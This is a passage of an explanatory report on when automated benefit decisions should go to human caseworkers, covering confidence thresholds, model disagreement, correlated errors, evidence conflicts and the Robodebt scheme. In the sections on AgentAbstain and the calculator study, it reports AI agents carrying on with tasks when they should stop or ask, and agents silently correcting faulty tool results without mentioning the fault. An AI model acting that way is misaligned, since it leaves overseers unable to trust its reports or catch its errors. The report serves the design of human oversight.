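4. **Set the threshold.** For a tolerated error rate ε, the threshold is the level that a share 1 − ε/2 of the weighted scores do not exceed. The method raises it for a new case if the copies disagree with the main model or are less confident.
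5. **Route the case.** If the model's confidence exceeds the threshold, its answer stands. Otherwise a person decides. The method also sends some cases to people because it expects to learn from them.

In an example with a tolerance of 5%, 1,000 equally weighted past cases and no adjustment for disagreeing copies, the model was wrong on 100 cases, including 25 on which its confidence was above 0.93. The other 975 scores are 0.93 or lower, so the threshold is about 0.93. A new claim with a confidence of 0.95 goes through, and one with 0.90 goes to a caseworker. If the model were wrong about the claim at 0.95, it would be making a more confident mistake than it made on at least 97.5% of past cases, which the method treats as too unlikely to need a check.

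The proof explains why the method uses half of ε. Call a case strange if its score beats at least a share 1 − ε/2 of the weighted scores it is compared with, and let u be the chance that the new case is strange. When two strange cases meet, only one can win, so wins among strange cases contribute at most u²/2. Wins over ordinary cases contribute at most u(1 − u). Therefore

u(1 − ε/2) ≤ u²/2 + u(1 − u),

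which simplifies to u ≤ ε. The rule lets a wrong answer through only if the new case is strange, so the chance of a wrong final decision is also at most ε.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that cases are independent draws from one stable population, so it may no longer apply after a recession or a change in benefit law. It also assumes that the method's probability of sending each past case to a person is known, and that reviewers are always right.

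The guarantee also covers all final decisions together, counting those made by people as correct. The error rate among unreviewed decisions can therefore be well above the target. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, on instructions to robots, the target was 5% and the overall error rate was 4.76%. But 50.8% of cases had gone to review, so all the counted errors were in the other 49.2%, and 9.7% of those decisions were wrong. If reviewers had made mistakes on 2% of their cases, the overall rate would have been about 5.8%. An agency that promises claimants a 5% error rate on automated decisions needs a different guarantee.

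An average can also hide differences between kinds of case. In a test on driving, a simpler conformal rule had an overall error rate below 5%, but its error rate was above 5% in two of six types of traffic situation. The same problem arises between groups of people.

The method reduced the number of reviews. In the driving test, with a target error rate of 5%, it sent 26.6% of cases to review and made errors on 4.36% of all cases. A fixed conformal threshold on the AI's original confidence sent 50.3% to review, counting the cases used to set the threshold. The new method's share fell from 43.8% in the first 1,000 cases to 25.6% in the last 1,000 as it learned. However, the experiments replaced human reviewers with benchmark labels or, in the driving test, a more detailed simulation. They also took shortcuts that the proof does not fully cover, such as using a single rule to select cases both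 for safety and for learning. With eight hate-speech detectors and a 5% target, average error rates ranged from 3.71% to 5.31%, so at least one slightly exceeded the target.

### Confidence in language models

One of several measures of a language model's confidence is the probability it gives each possible next token, or small piece of text. If the answer is a single letter, such as A for pay and B for refuse, these probabilities work much like a classifier's. In a longer answer they also depend on the wording, so a model may give a true sentence a low probability because it could have expressed the same fact in several other ways.

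Stated confidence is the answer a model gives when asked how sure it is. It is easy to obtain, even when the provider does not reveal token probabilities, but it may not match the model's actual accuracy.

A third option is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it words its answers, and count how often the most common answer appears. If eight of ten runs refuse a claim, agreement is 80%. This also works for long answers if a person or program groups those with the same meaning. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, and if the model misreads a payslip the same way every time, agreement will be 100% despite the error. Agreement between different models is a separate signal.

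Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of confidence on 1,100 video clips of workplaces, in which Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, had to spot hazards. Confidence inferred from the probabilities of the two possible answers had an AUROC of 0.803. When the researchers asked a yes-or-no follow-up question and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence, the AUROC was 0.642. With a fixed conformal threshold and a 5% error target, 35.1% of the clips needed review with the first score and 57.1% with the second. On the robot instructions, switching scores changed the review rate by only 2.2 percentage points. Results from such a small model are weak evidence about the largest current models.

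The wording and layout of a request can also change a model's answer and its confidence. Delaunay asked decision models two questions in one request instead of in separate requests. This changed 15.2% of the answers to the multiple-choice question from Nimble-9B, one of the larger models in the audit. Shuffling the options changed 9.8% of the answers from Tev1-0.8B, one of the smallest models. An agency should therefore calibrate confidence using the exact request and software version it will use in practice.

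If an agency lets the model decide when to call a person, instead of using a confidence score, the model has to stop at the right times. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 17 models working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Each of the 263 tasks had two versions, one that the agent should complete and one with a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, that should make it refuse or ask for clarification. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly for 59.5% of the tasks, and 13 of the 17 models did so for fewer than half. Models that were better at completing tasks were not much better at stopping when they should. *AgentAbstain* did not measure confidence scores, so a separate routing rule might do better with the same models.

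### When low confidence finds few disagreements

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepResearchGuard, a system that supervises AI agents that search the web and write reports. A guard model checks the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the finished report, and gives each judgement a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence falls below a threshold of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the system's current level of caution, a person has to confirm or change the judgement.

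In runs on 828 test requests with five models, the system requested human intervention 45 to 94 times per run. People disagreed with the guard in only one or two of those cases. Most checks were of sources, which took about 53 seconds each, while reports took about 57 seconds each. In the run with 94 interventions, people would have spent about 80 minutes on sources and reports alone.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the guard was usually right even when its confidence was low. That would mean these reviews were not worth doing, because people disagreed with the guard in only 1% to 4% of them, which is below the agency's break-even point of 7% even if they were right every time they disagreed. But the system asked people to confirm a judgement the guard had already made, which is when automation bias is most likely, so some of the agreement may have been deference.

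The disagreement rate also has no matching rate for confident judgements to compare it with. Low confidence could still be a useful signal if, for example, people would have disagreed with 2% of the uncertain judgements and 0.1% of the confident ones. To find out, the researchers would have had to give people a random sample of confident judgements as well.

Other results from the study suggest that many errors were among the confident judgements. At the request stage, the guards missed between 33% and 45% of the benchmark's 628 harmful or defective requests, or roughly 210 to 280. People checked only two to eight requests per run, so nearly all the misses would have remained even if every check had caught an error. Huang and colleagues note that a model that refers fewer cases to people may simply be overconfident.

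The study is therefore evidence against applying a fixed threshold to stated confidence that hasn't been tested. It does not show that confidence is useless in general, because the guards' numbers were never calibrated against known errors and the five models are now old.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

A classifier can assign high confidence to a novel claim because it has to divide its probability among the answers it was trained to give, and the claim may share a few features with thousands of ordinary ones.

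In Delaunay's audit, Laya-421M was the most accurate of the decision models on ordinary pairs of sentences, answering 96% correctly. A second benchmark contained pairs in which shared words are misleading. For example, "If the tenant moved out, the payments stopped" does not imply that the tenant moved out. On pairs like this, where a sentence contains a statement without asserting it, Laya-421M and the other model with fewer than a billion parameters were right only 16% to 21% of the time. Their calibration error on the benchmark rose to about 0.18. All the models with at least three billion parameters avoided this failure, but larger models may have blind spots that this benchmark does not test.

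Temperature scaling on ordinary cases cannot reveal such a problem. The correction in *Careful Judge* offers partial protection because it tracks how much it has learned about similar cases. In one version, it computes

probability of yes = Φ(evidence ÷ √(1 + uncertainty)),

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution, and uncertainty is the variance of the correction. With evidence of 2 and no uncertainty, the probability is 97.7%. If the method has seen few similar cases and the uncertainty is 3, it falls to 84.1%, which may be low enough to trigger a review. This works only if the method can recognize which cases are similar. A random sample of confident decisions is a useful check on any such method, because it can find errors that no score predicted.

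### Doubt that a reviewer cannot resolve

Selecting claims for review by low confidence can also send reviewers ambiguous claims that they can decide no better than the model. Zhang and colleagues measure this ambiguity as the expected squared error that even the best possible predictor would have. If 60% of claims with identical files should be paid and 40% refused, the best prediction for each claim is a 60% chance that it should be paid, and the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

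The method sends such cases to a person, which makes sense if the person always knows the right answer. But a caseworker who sees only the same file as the system would also choose payment and be wrong 40% of the time. The review would gain nothing, yet a rule that ranks claims by confidence alone would put these claims at the top of the review list.

If the agency's accuracy checks show that reviewers do no better than the system on such claims, the reviewers may need more information, such as a missing payslip or details from a phone call to an employer.

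A system can also learn to detect missing evidence directly. Chandrasekaran's model includes "to be decided" as a possible answer and is trained on examples in which the text supports neither yes nor no. It can then be 95% confident that the evidence is insufficient, a case that a rule that flags only low confidence would miss. The model still answered yes or no in about 20% of the test examples that should have stayed undecided, with an average confidence of 74% when it answered yes and 67% when it answered no. When the model correctly marks a claim as undecided, the agency could first ask the claimant for the missing document and call in a caseworker only if the new evidence leaves the answer in doubt.

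## Disagreement between models or detectors

If the agency's system misreads a payslip, it may report the same confidence as when it reads one correctly. A second model that reads the payslip correctly will propose a different decision, and the agency can see that difference before anyone knows the right answer. Such disagreement differs from variation among repeated runs of a single model, which measures that model's confidence, and from conflict between the documents in a file.

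If one model would pay a claim and another would refuse it, one of them is wrong. This is true whether the models come from different companies or are copies of one model, trained with only the random numbers changed. Detectors that look for different faults can disagree without either being wrong. For example, if a forgery detector flags a claim and a detector for arithmetic mistakes does not, they may both be right.

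### Equally accurate models with different answers

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give different predictions for the same person. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity. They measured it on COMPAS data, which researchers use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one changed the prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the similarly accurate models a developer chose.

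Marx and colleagues give an example in which equally accurate models disagree on half the cases. There are 100 cases, with two yes-or-no facts about each, and the right answer is yes when exactly one of the facts is true. Four simple models are each right on 75 cases, and each is wrong on a different 25, so any two of them disagree on 50.

In this example, the number of models that disagree with the proposed decision is a more useful signal than whether any model disagrees. On every case, three models are right and one is wrong, so a rule that sends a case to review whenever any model disagrees would send all 100. But if one model makes the decisions and the other three only check it, all three disagree with it on exactly the 25 cases it gets wrong, and only one disagrees on each of the other 75.

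Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the agency's system is wrong on 4% of claims and a second model is wrong on 5%, they will disagree on at most 9%, or 900 claims a day.

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the vote split, which counts how many models favour each answer. The variance of the models' probabilities, which is their average squared distance from the mean, also reflects how far apart they are. Suppose five copies of the agency's system estimate the probability that each of three claims should be paid.

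| | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five estimates | 0.45, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Votes to pay (0.5 or above) | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Variance | 0.002 | 0.109 | 0.017 |

Claims A and B have the same vote split for different reasons. All five copies give uncertain estimates for A, while one copy's estimate for B is nearly certain and contradicts the other four. The vote on C is unanimous, but the estimates still vary widely. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two models with nearly equal performance that make the same yes-or-no predictions, so a vote count would miss that they put one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%.

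None of these measures is enough on its own to rank claims. Ranking by variance alone would put A last, even though A's average is closest to 50%.

### Combining agreement with stability

Banerjee and colleagues developed a score that takes the average of several models' probabilities and then tests how stable each model's output is:

score = |average probability − 0.5| − average change when the input changes slightly.

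The first part of the score is the ensemble margin, which is how far the models' average probability is from 50%. The second part measures how far each model's probability moves when small random changes are added to the numbers that represent the case inside the model. It is meant to detect cases where the models agree but are close to changing their answers. Cases with low scores go to a person.

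Claim C has a margin of 0.30 and claim B has a margin of 0.26. If small changes move the estimates by an average of 0.15 for C and 0.02 for B, their scores are 0.15 and 0.24. With a threshold of 0.20, C would go to a caseworker despite the unanimous vote, and B would not.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on four tasks with two possible answers: whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a film review is positive, whether a bank customer will open a term deposit, and whether a person earns more than $50,000. For each set-up, they trained 100 copies of a language model with different random numbers, all with error rates within 3 percentage points of the best copy's. They drew groups of various sizes from the 100, repeating each draw 500 times. The table compares one model with the average of ten in five of the set-ups. BERT, RoBERTa and T0 are older language models.

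| Per 1,000 cases, one model → ten models | Reviews | Errors sent to review | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 207 → 306 | 83 → 111 | 68 → 29 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 160 → 215 | 61 → 64 | 61 → 32 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 154 → 191 | 51 → 51 | 32 → 21 |
| Bank customers, T0 | 236 → 262 | 97 → 104 | 102 → 82 |
| Incomes, T0 | 249 → 282 | 96 → 105 | 86 → 66 |

Missed errors fell in every set-up. They fell most for sentence pairs with BERT, where 99 more reviews per 1,000 cases came with 39 fewer missed errors. Three models were enough for most of that reduction, bringing missed errors down to 36 per 1,000. The test had only 408 sentence pairs, so the full reduction was from about 28 missed errors to 12.

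Better selection of cases accounts for only part of the gain. With BERT on sentence pairs, reviewers received 28 more errors, and averaging ten models, which is more accurate than using a single model, prevented another 11. On film reviews, the whole gain came from better predictions; reviewers checked 37 more film reviews but found no additional errors. In the remaining three set-ups, better predictions account for roughly half of the gain or more.

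The number of reviews also rises in this comparison. A single model with a stricter threshold would have sent more cases to people too, and might have caught some of the same errors. To learn whether ten models select better cases for review than one, the agency should compare the two approaches with each limited to 500 reviews a day.

The stability test may not be worth the computation, since it requires running every model on many altered versions of each case. Banerjee and colleagues checked how closely several scores tracked disagreement among all 100 models. With groups of ten models, the full score and the margin alone tracked it about equally well, with rank correlations that differed by no more than 0.01 in all six set-ups they examined. On the income data, the margin alone did slightly better.

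### When models are wrong together

In the bank test, ten models missed 82 errors per 1,000 cases, and the full set of 100 still missed 54 of those errors. Adding more models could not expose those 54 because the models agreed on the wrong answer. They all started from the same base model and were trained on the same data.

Models from different companies also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers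 and designs. As models improve, a second model's opinion may therefore become less independent.

Some of this agreement could come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key for a set of numerical estimation questions, on which different models' errors had a correlation of 0.591. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause.

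When a decision has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong always agree. What matters to the agency is therefore how often they err on the same claim. If each model is wrong on a share e of claims and their errors have a correlation of r, both are wrong on

e² + r × e × (1 − e).

*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of AI judges to check product data. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The next table applies those figures to the agency's 10,000 daily claims, assuming that its system and a second model are each wrong on 4% of them.

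| Correlation of errors | Errors the two models share | Claims on which they disagree | System errors among those claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16 | 768 | 384 |
| 0.34 (different families) | 147 | 506 | 253 |
| 0.53 (same family) | 220 | 360 | 180 |

The system is wrong on half of the disputed claims in every row, because two equally accurate models are wrong equally often when they disagree. A disagreement is therefore as good a reason for review when errors are correlated, but there are fewer disagreements. If the agency can review 500 claims, it would catch about 250 errors in either of the first two rows, and 180 with a second model from the same family. Errors that both models make would be missed however many reviewers the agency hired, unless another signal flagged them.

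Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *SynthAVE* estimates how many independent votes a panel of n judges is worth as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

The panel's 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.8. The panel still did better than any single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have made all nine wrong on less than one item. If the nine gave the same wrong answer on each of those 51 items, 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

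Correlated errors harm voting more than routing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including about nine in ten of those the vote got wrong. A rule based on dissent could have sent those questions to a person, but it would also have sent every question on which a lone dissenter was wrong. The rule therefore needs a test of how often dissent signals an error.

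### Finding a second opinion with different errors

The usual way to reduce shared errors is to choose models or detectors that use different data or methods. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. Majority votes of the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The difference was often small, such as 9.0 wrong answers per 100 instead of 9.9 on MMLU-Pro. It was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right answers per 100, and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. A routing rule could send the unanswered questions to a person.

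A second model can also help detect confident errors, which the first model's own confidence cannot reveal. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model process the first model's answer without generating its own, which keeps the added computation low. The second model's scores identified wrong answers better than the first model's uncertainty did on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and mathematics.

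If a different model is also less accurate, more of its disagreements with the system will come from its own errors. Suppose the agency's second model is wrong on 12% of claims but its errors are independent of the system's. The two would disagree on 1,504 claims a day, including 352 of the system's 400 errors. This would include more system errors than disagreements with the accurate model from another family, but only 23% of the disputed claims would be system errors. If the agency reviewed 500 of them at random, it would catch about 117 errors, compared with 250 using the accurate model. The weaker model would be the better choice only if the agency had many more reviewers or another signal, such as confidence, to rank the disputed claims.

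Different models may still make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty record. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave AI agents chemistry questions and a database that sometimes returned a wrong value. Five models from four companies used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could determine by software whether they had. If the agency's tax record for a claimant is wrong, a second model that reads the same record will probably agree with the first. Checking the employer's payroll data could expose the error.

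### Detectors that look for different things

Adeniji and colleagues also studied agents solving arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong results. One detector looked for signs that the agent had repeated a calculation to check it, and another for signs that the wrong result had affected later steps. In one case the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent carried on with 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the mistake. The first detector correctly reported no check, and the second correctly reported that the error had not spread.

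Such silent corrections were common, making up 10% to 85% of the calculator faults whose effects the software could trace, depending on the model. A rule that treated every difference between these detectors as a dispute would send many of these corrected faults to a person unnecessarily. A better rule would use each detector's result as a separate input and learn from past cases which combinations go with errors.

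Each detector also needs its own test against human judgement, and simple agreement can make a poor detector look good. One of the researchers reviewed 81 records of agents' work where the checking detector's label could be compared with a person's.

| | Reviewer found a check | Reviewer found no check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reported a check | 4 | 12 |
| Detector reported no check | 2 | 63 |

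The detector agreed with the reviewer on 67 records (82.7%). But a detector that always reported no check would have agreed on 75 (92.6%), because real checks were rare. The reviewer confirmed only 4 of the 16 checks the detector reported. Most of the false reports came from agents that repeated a calculation because they were stuck in a loop.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

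kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The detector reported no check on 65 of the 81 records, and the reviewer reported none on 75. Two labellers who gave answers at random at those rates would agree 75.8% of the time. The observed agreement was 82.7%, so kappa is (0.827 − 0.758) ÷ (1 − 0.758), or about 0.29. The same correction applies to the agency's models. If two models each pay 95% of claims, they would agree on 90.5% even if each chose which claims to pay at random.

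The reviewer in this audit chose which records to examine and could see the detector's labels, which may have affected the result. Adeniji and colleagues therefore had two other people label 40 randomly chosen records without seeing any earlier labels. One person's kappa with the detector was 0.28 and the other's was −0.18, but their kappa with each other was only 0.29. The low scores may be due as much to an unclear question as to a bad detector. If two caseworkers can't agree on what counts as a fault, no detector can match them both, so the agency should have two caseworkers label the same files independently before it replaces a detector with a low kappa.

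## Consistency of the evidence in a case

When two models agree because they rely on the same wrong tax record, other documents in the file can still contradict it. If the tax record shows wages for September and an employer's letter shows that the job ended in June, at least one of the documents is wrong or incomplete.

Evidence consistency is how far the pieces of evidence in a case support the same conclusion. It is a property of the case file, whereas confidence and disagreement are properties of the models that assess it. A model can be 97% confident in a refusal even when the employer's letter conflicts with the tax records, because it gives the letter almost no weight. It can also be unsure how the benefit rules apply when every document agrees.

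### Contradictory, missing, stale and duplicated evidence

Evidence can be unreliable in several ways, and only some of them need a caseworker straight away.

| Evidence | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | A payslip and a payroll record show different wages for the same month | A caseworker finds out which is right |
| Missing | The file has a yearly income but no monthly figures | The agency requests the monthly figures |
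| Stale | The address on file dates from before the claimant moved | The agency updates the record before relying on it |
| Duplicated | One job appears twice, under two spellings of the employer's name | The software merges the entries and recalculates |

Duplicates are easy to overlook because they make a file look more consistent. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 50% chance that a claimant worked in September, and a wage record for that month is four times as likely to exist if the claimant did. One record raises the probability that the claimant worked to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. But if the second record is a copy of the first, the probability should stay at 80%. A tax record and a benefits record that both come from the employer's payroll count as one source, so the agency has to store where each figure came from.

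Preventing bad records can be cheaper than detecting them later. In *Handling of personal information Department of Human Services PAYG data matching program*, Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, advised the department to review how it validated data at entry and to audit regularly whether customer records were complete, accurate and up to date.

### A claim with two incomes

The simplest consistency check compares the same fact in two records and flags any difference above a set tolerance. When the fact is income, both figures must refer to the same person, period and kind of income, such as pay before tax.

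Suppose a café worker receives a benefit from July to December and declares no income for those months. The tax register shows that she earned 12,000 euros that year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every euro of monthly income above 200 euros. If the agency spreads the 12,000 euros evenly over the year, she appears to have earned 1,000 euros a month. That implies an overpayment of 400 euros a month, or 2,400 euros in total.

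But the register covers twelve months and her declarations cover six. She could have earned anything from 0 to 12,000 euros between July and December and still have the same yearly total, so the total neither confirms nor contradicts what she declared. The file lacks the monthly figures, but the agency can request them from the employer without using a review place. They could show any of the following.

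| Monthly payroll figures | Evidence | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros a month until June, then nothing | Consistent | 0 |
| 11,500 euros by June and 500 in September | Contradictory | 150 euros |
| 6,000 euros by June, entered twice in the register | Duplicated | 0 |
| 1,000 euros every month | Contradictory | 2,400 euros |

Averaging gives the right answer only in the last row. In the second and fourth rows, the claim should go to a caseworker, who should not assume that the payroll is right, because a mismatch does not show which record is wrong. The 500 euros in September could be another worker's pay, entered under the wrong name. *Studies of Welfare Populations* (2002) notes that researchers who compare income surveys with administrative records seldom have access to the true values.

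### Checking whether a document supports a claim

A language model can check evidence that field comparisons cannot, such as a letter from an employer. The agency first breaks the reasons for a proposed decision into single statements, such as "the claimant's job ended in June", and pairs each with the passage meant to support it. The model then labels each passage as supporting the statement, contradicting it or doing neither. The routing rule can count the contradictions and the unsupported statements.

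Delaunay's smallest models often failed at this kind of task when a passage contained the words of a statement without asserting it. Small error rates also add up over a file. If a check wrongly reports a contradiction for 2% of statements, each file contains ten statements, and errors are independent, the check will flag about 18% of files without contradictions. At 10,000 claims a day, that would be around 1,800 false alarms, with only 500 review places available. The agency should measure false alarms per file, not per statement.

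A support check also takes the document at face value. A forged letter can support a statement perfectly.

### Signed Evidence Flow

*Signed Evidence Flow* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) looks for conflict among the inputs to a fitted prediction model. The method first calculates how much each input pushes the model's score towards or away from an outcome. In a logistic model, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. For other models, the method replaces one input at a time with a typical value and measures the change in the score.

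Support is the sum of the contributions in favour of the outcome, and opposition is the sum of those against it. Then

conflict = 2 × the smaller of support and opposition ÷ (support + opposition).

Conflict is 0 when all the evidence points one way and 1 when the two sides are equal. To measure stability, the method refits the model on resampled data and records how often each contribution keeps its direction, with more weight on large contributions. It multiplies (1 − conflict) by stability and sends the cases with the lowest results to review.

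Two claims with the same confidence can differ in how much their evidence conflicts. In this example, the decision changes at the point where support equals opposition.

| | Claim D | Claim E |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Opposition | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Support minus opposition | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Confidence | 88% | 88% |
| Conflict | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Opoku and Banahene prove that higher conflict makes a decision easier to flip if the total amount of evidence stays the same. This result does not apply to the comparison between D and E, because their totals differ. Moving 1.0 of evidence from support to opposition would flip either claim. D is more fragile only if errors grow with the size of the contributions. In that case, D would flip if the true support were 50% below the model's figure and the true opposition 50% above it, while E would need errors of 83%. Experiments are therefore needed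 to test whether conflict reveals errors that confidence misses.

Opoku and Banahene took the most confident half of a model's predictions and compared error rates in the least and most conflicted quarters of that half.

| Data set | Errors, least conflicted | Errors, most conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Diabetes | 5.0% | 17.7% |
| Blood donation | 16.2% | 24.4% |
| German credit | 12.5% | 16.0% |
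| Credit-card default | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| Bank marketing | 17.6% | 0.7% |

On the three health-related data sets, among predictions that already looked safe, those with more conflict were riskier. On the last two, the relationship was reversed, so an agency that reviewed the most conflicted cases would have checked the safest ones. Opoku and Banahene suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that in many cases the evidence these models used was consistent but led to the wrong prediction.

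Confidence alone was usually a better signal than conflict alone. Across four small benchmark tasks, reviewing the 30% of predictions with the most conflict cut the error rate among the rest from 2.7% to 0.3%, while reviewing the 30% with the lowest confidence cut it to about 0.1%. In a harder task with seven types of forest cover, the rates were 24.7% with conflict and 24.1% with confidence, and combining the two gave no further improvement. On eight of ten additional data sets, low confidence was the best single score for ranking errors among confident predictions. The clearest exception was Magic Telescope, a physics data set, where conflict had an AUROC of 0.722 and low confidence 0.568. Reviewing the 30% of its confident predictions with the most conflict cut the error rate among the rest from about 12.4% to 6.6%.

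Conflict can still help as an additional input, because a model trained to predict errors can learn whether high conflict goes with more errors or fewer. Adding it to confidence and a measure of how widely the contributions were spread improved the ranking on most of the ten data sets. Opoku and Banahene propose a test called ScopeGate for rules that send cases to review based on high conflict alone. The test requires a sample of cases with known answers and at least 20 errors. It shuffles the errors among the cases many times and checks whether the real link between conflict and error is stronger than nearly all the shuffled ones. Only two of the ten data sets, Electricity and Magic Telescope, passed consistently.

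None of these experiments compared documents. If the agency's model gives no weight to the employer's letter, the claim can have low conflict despite an obvious contradiction in the file. Signed Evidence Flow can therefore supplement a comparison of records but not replace it.

### How Robodebt turned mismatches into debts

Australia's Department of Human Services had for years compared benefit recipients' declared earnings with tax records and treated a mismatch as a reason for human review. According to the Royal Commission's 2023 overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers used to select about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the gap, the officer required employers to provide more specific pay information.

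The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, changed what followed a mismatch. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The department took a recipient's annual employment income from the tax office.
2. It averaged that income over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared each average with the income the recipient had declared for that fortnight.
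4. Where the average was higher, it invited the recipient to show that they had not under-reported their income.
5. If the recipient failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

The law tied benefits to actual fortnightly income, so the calculation was unlawful as well as inaccurate. In the café worker's case, the calculation would have produced the false debt of 2,400 euros.

The first stage covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Some notices went to old addresses, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, although the scheme asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. By 27 January 2017, 99,404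 people had debts calculated by averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The scheme's software also introduced errors into the evidence. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names.

Removing manual checks was central to the expected savings, but it also removed the step at which an officer could have obtained the missing pay records. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a staff whistleblower's complaint that officers were not allowed to check automated results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided.

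But having staff handle the cases was not enough, because the manual version the department ran in 2015 still used tax data to raise debts when people did not respond. According to the excerpts, the pilot's results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. The older reviews were safer because officers looked for better evidence before raising a debt. Clarke attributes the scheme's failure to poor data-matching, faulty inference and inadequate legal foundations, and no routing rule could have fixed the legal foundations.

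The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. By then the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, and some of the people it pursued had died by suicide. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, who could have spotted that the scheme was comparing yearly income with fortnightly income.

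### Honest people with inconsistent records

Even a lawful rule may send the wrong people to review. Records are harder to match for someone who works odd shifts for three employers than for someone with one steady job. An expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging income is unlikely to be accurate for people who don't work standard full-time hours. It is particularly misleading for students because the academic year doesn't match the tax year. The Royal Commission also found that people with irregular earnings could hardly avoid some inaccuracies when they declared their income.

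Suppose 2,000 of the agency's 10,000 daily claims come from irregular earners. A crude check flags 600 of those claims, and the system's decision is wrong on 30 of them (5%). It also flags 160 claims from people with steady jobs, and the decision is wrong on 40 of those (25%). Overall, the decision is wrong on 9% of the flagged claims, which is above the agency's 7% break-even point. Yet 600 of the 760 reviews are not worth doing, because the error rate for the irregular earners' flagged claims is below that point.

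The objection therefore holds for crude checks, but the agency can improve the check without ignoring mismatches. Suppose it obtains monthly payroll figures for the 600 claims, and these explain the mismatch in 500 of them. If the other 100 contain 25 of the 30 errors, their error rate is also 25%. The agency would then find 65 errors by reviewing 260 claims, instead of 70 by reviewing 760. It should request the figures from employers where it can, and keep paying claimants while it waits, so that its incomplete records do not harm irregular earners.

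A consistent file can still be fraudulent. Someone who forges a payslip will make it match the declared income, so a rule that sends only mismatched files to human review will miss the forgery. Payroll figures obtained directly from the employer could expose it, but only if the agency also requests them for some consistent files.

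## Reversibility and the cost of an error

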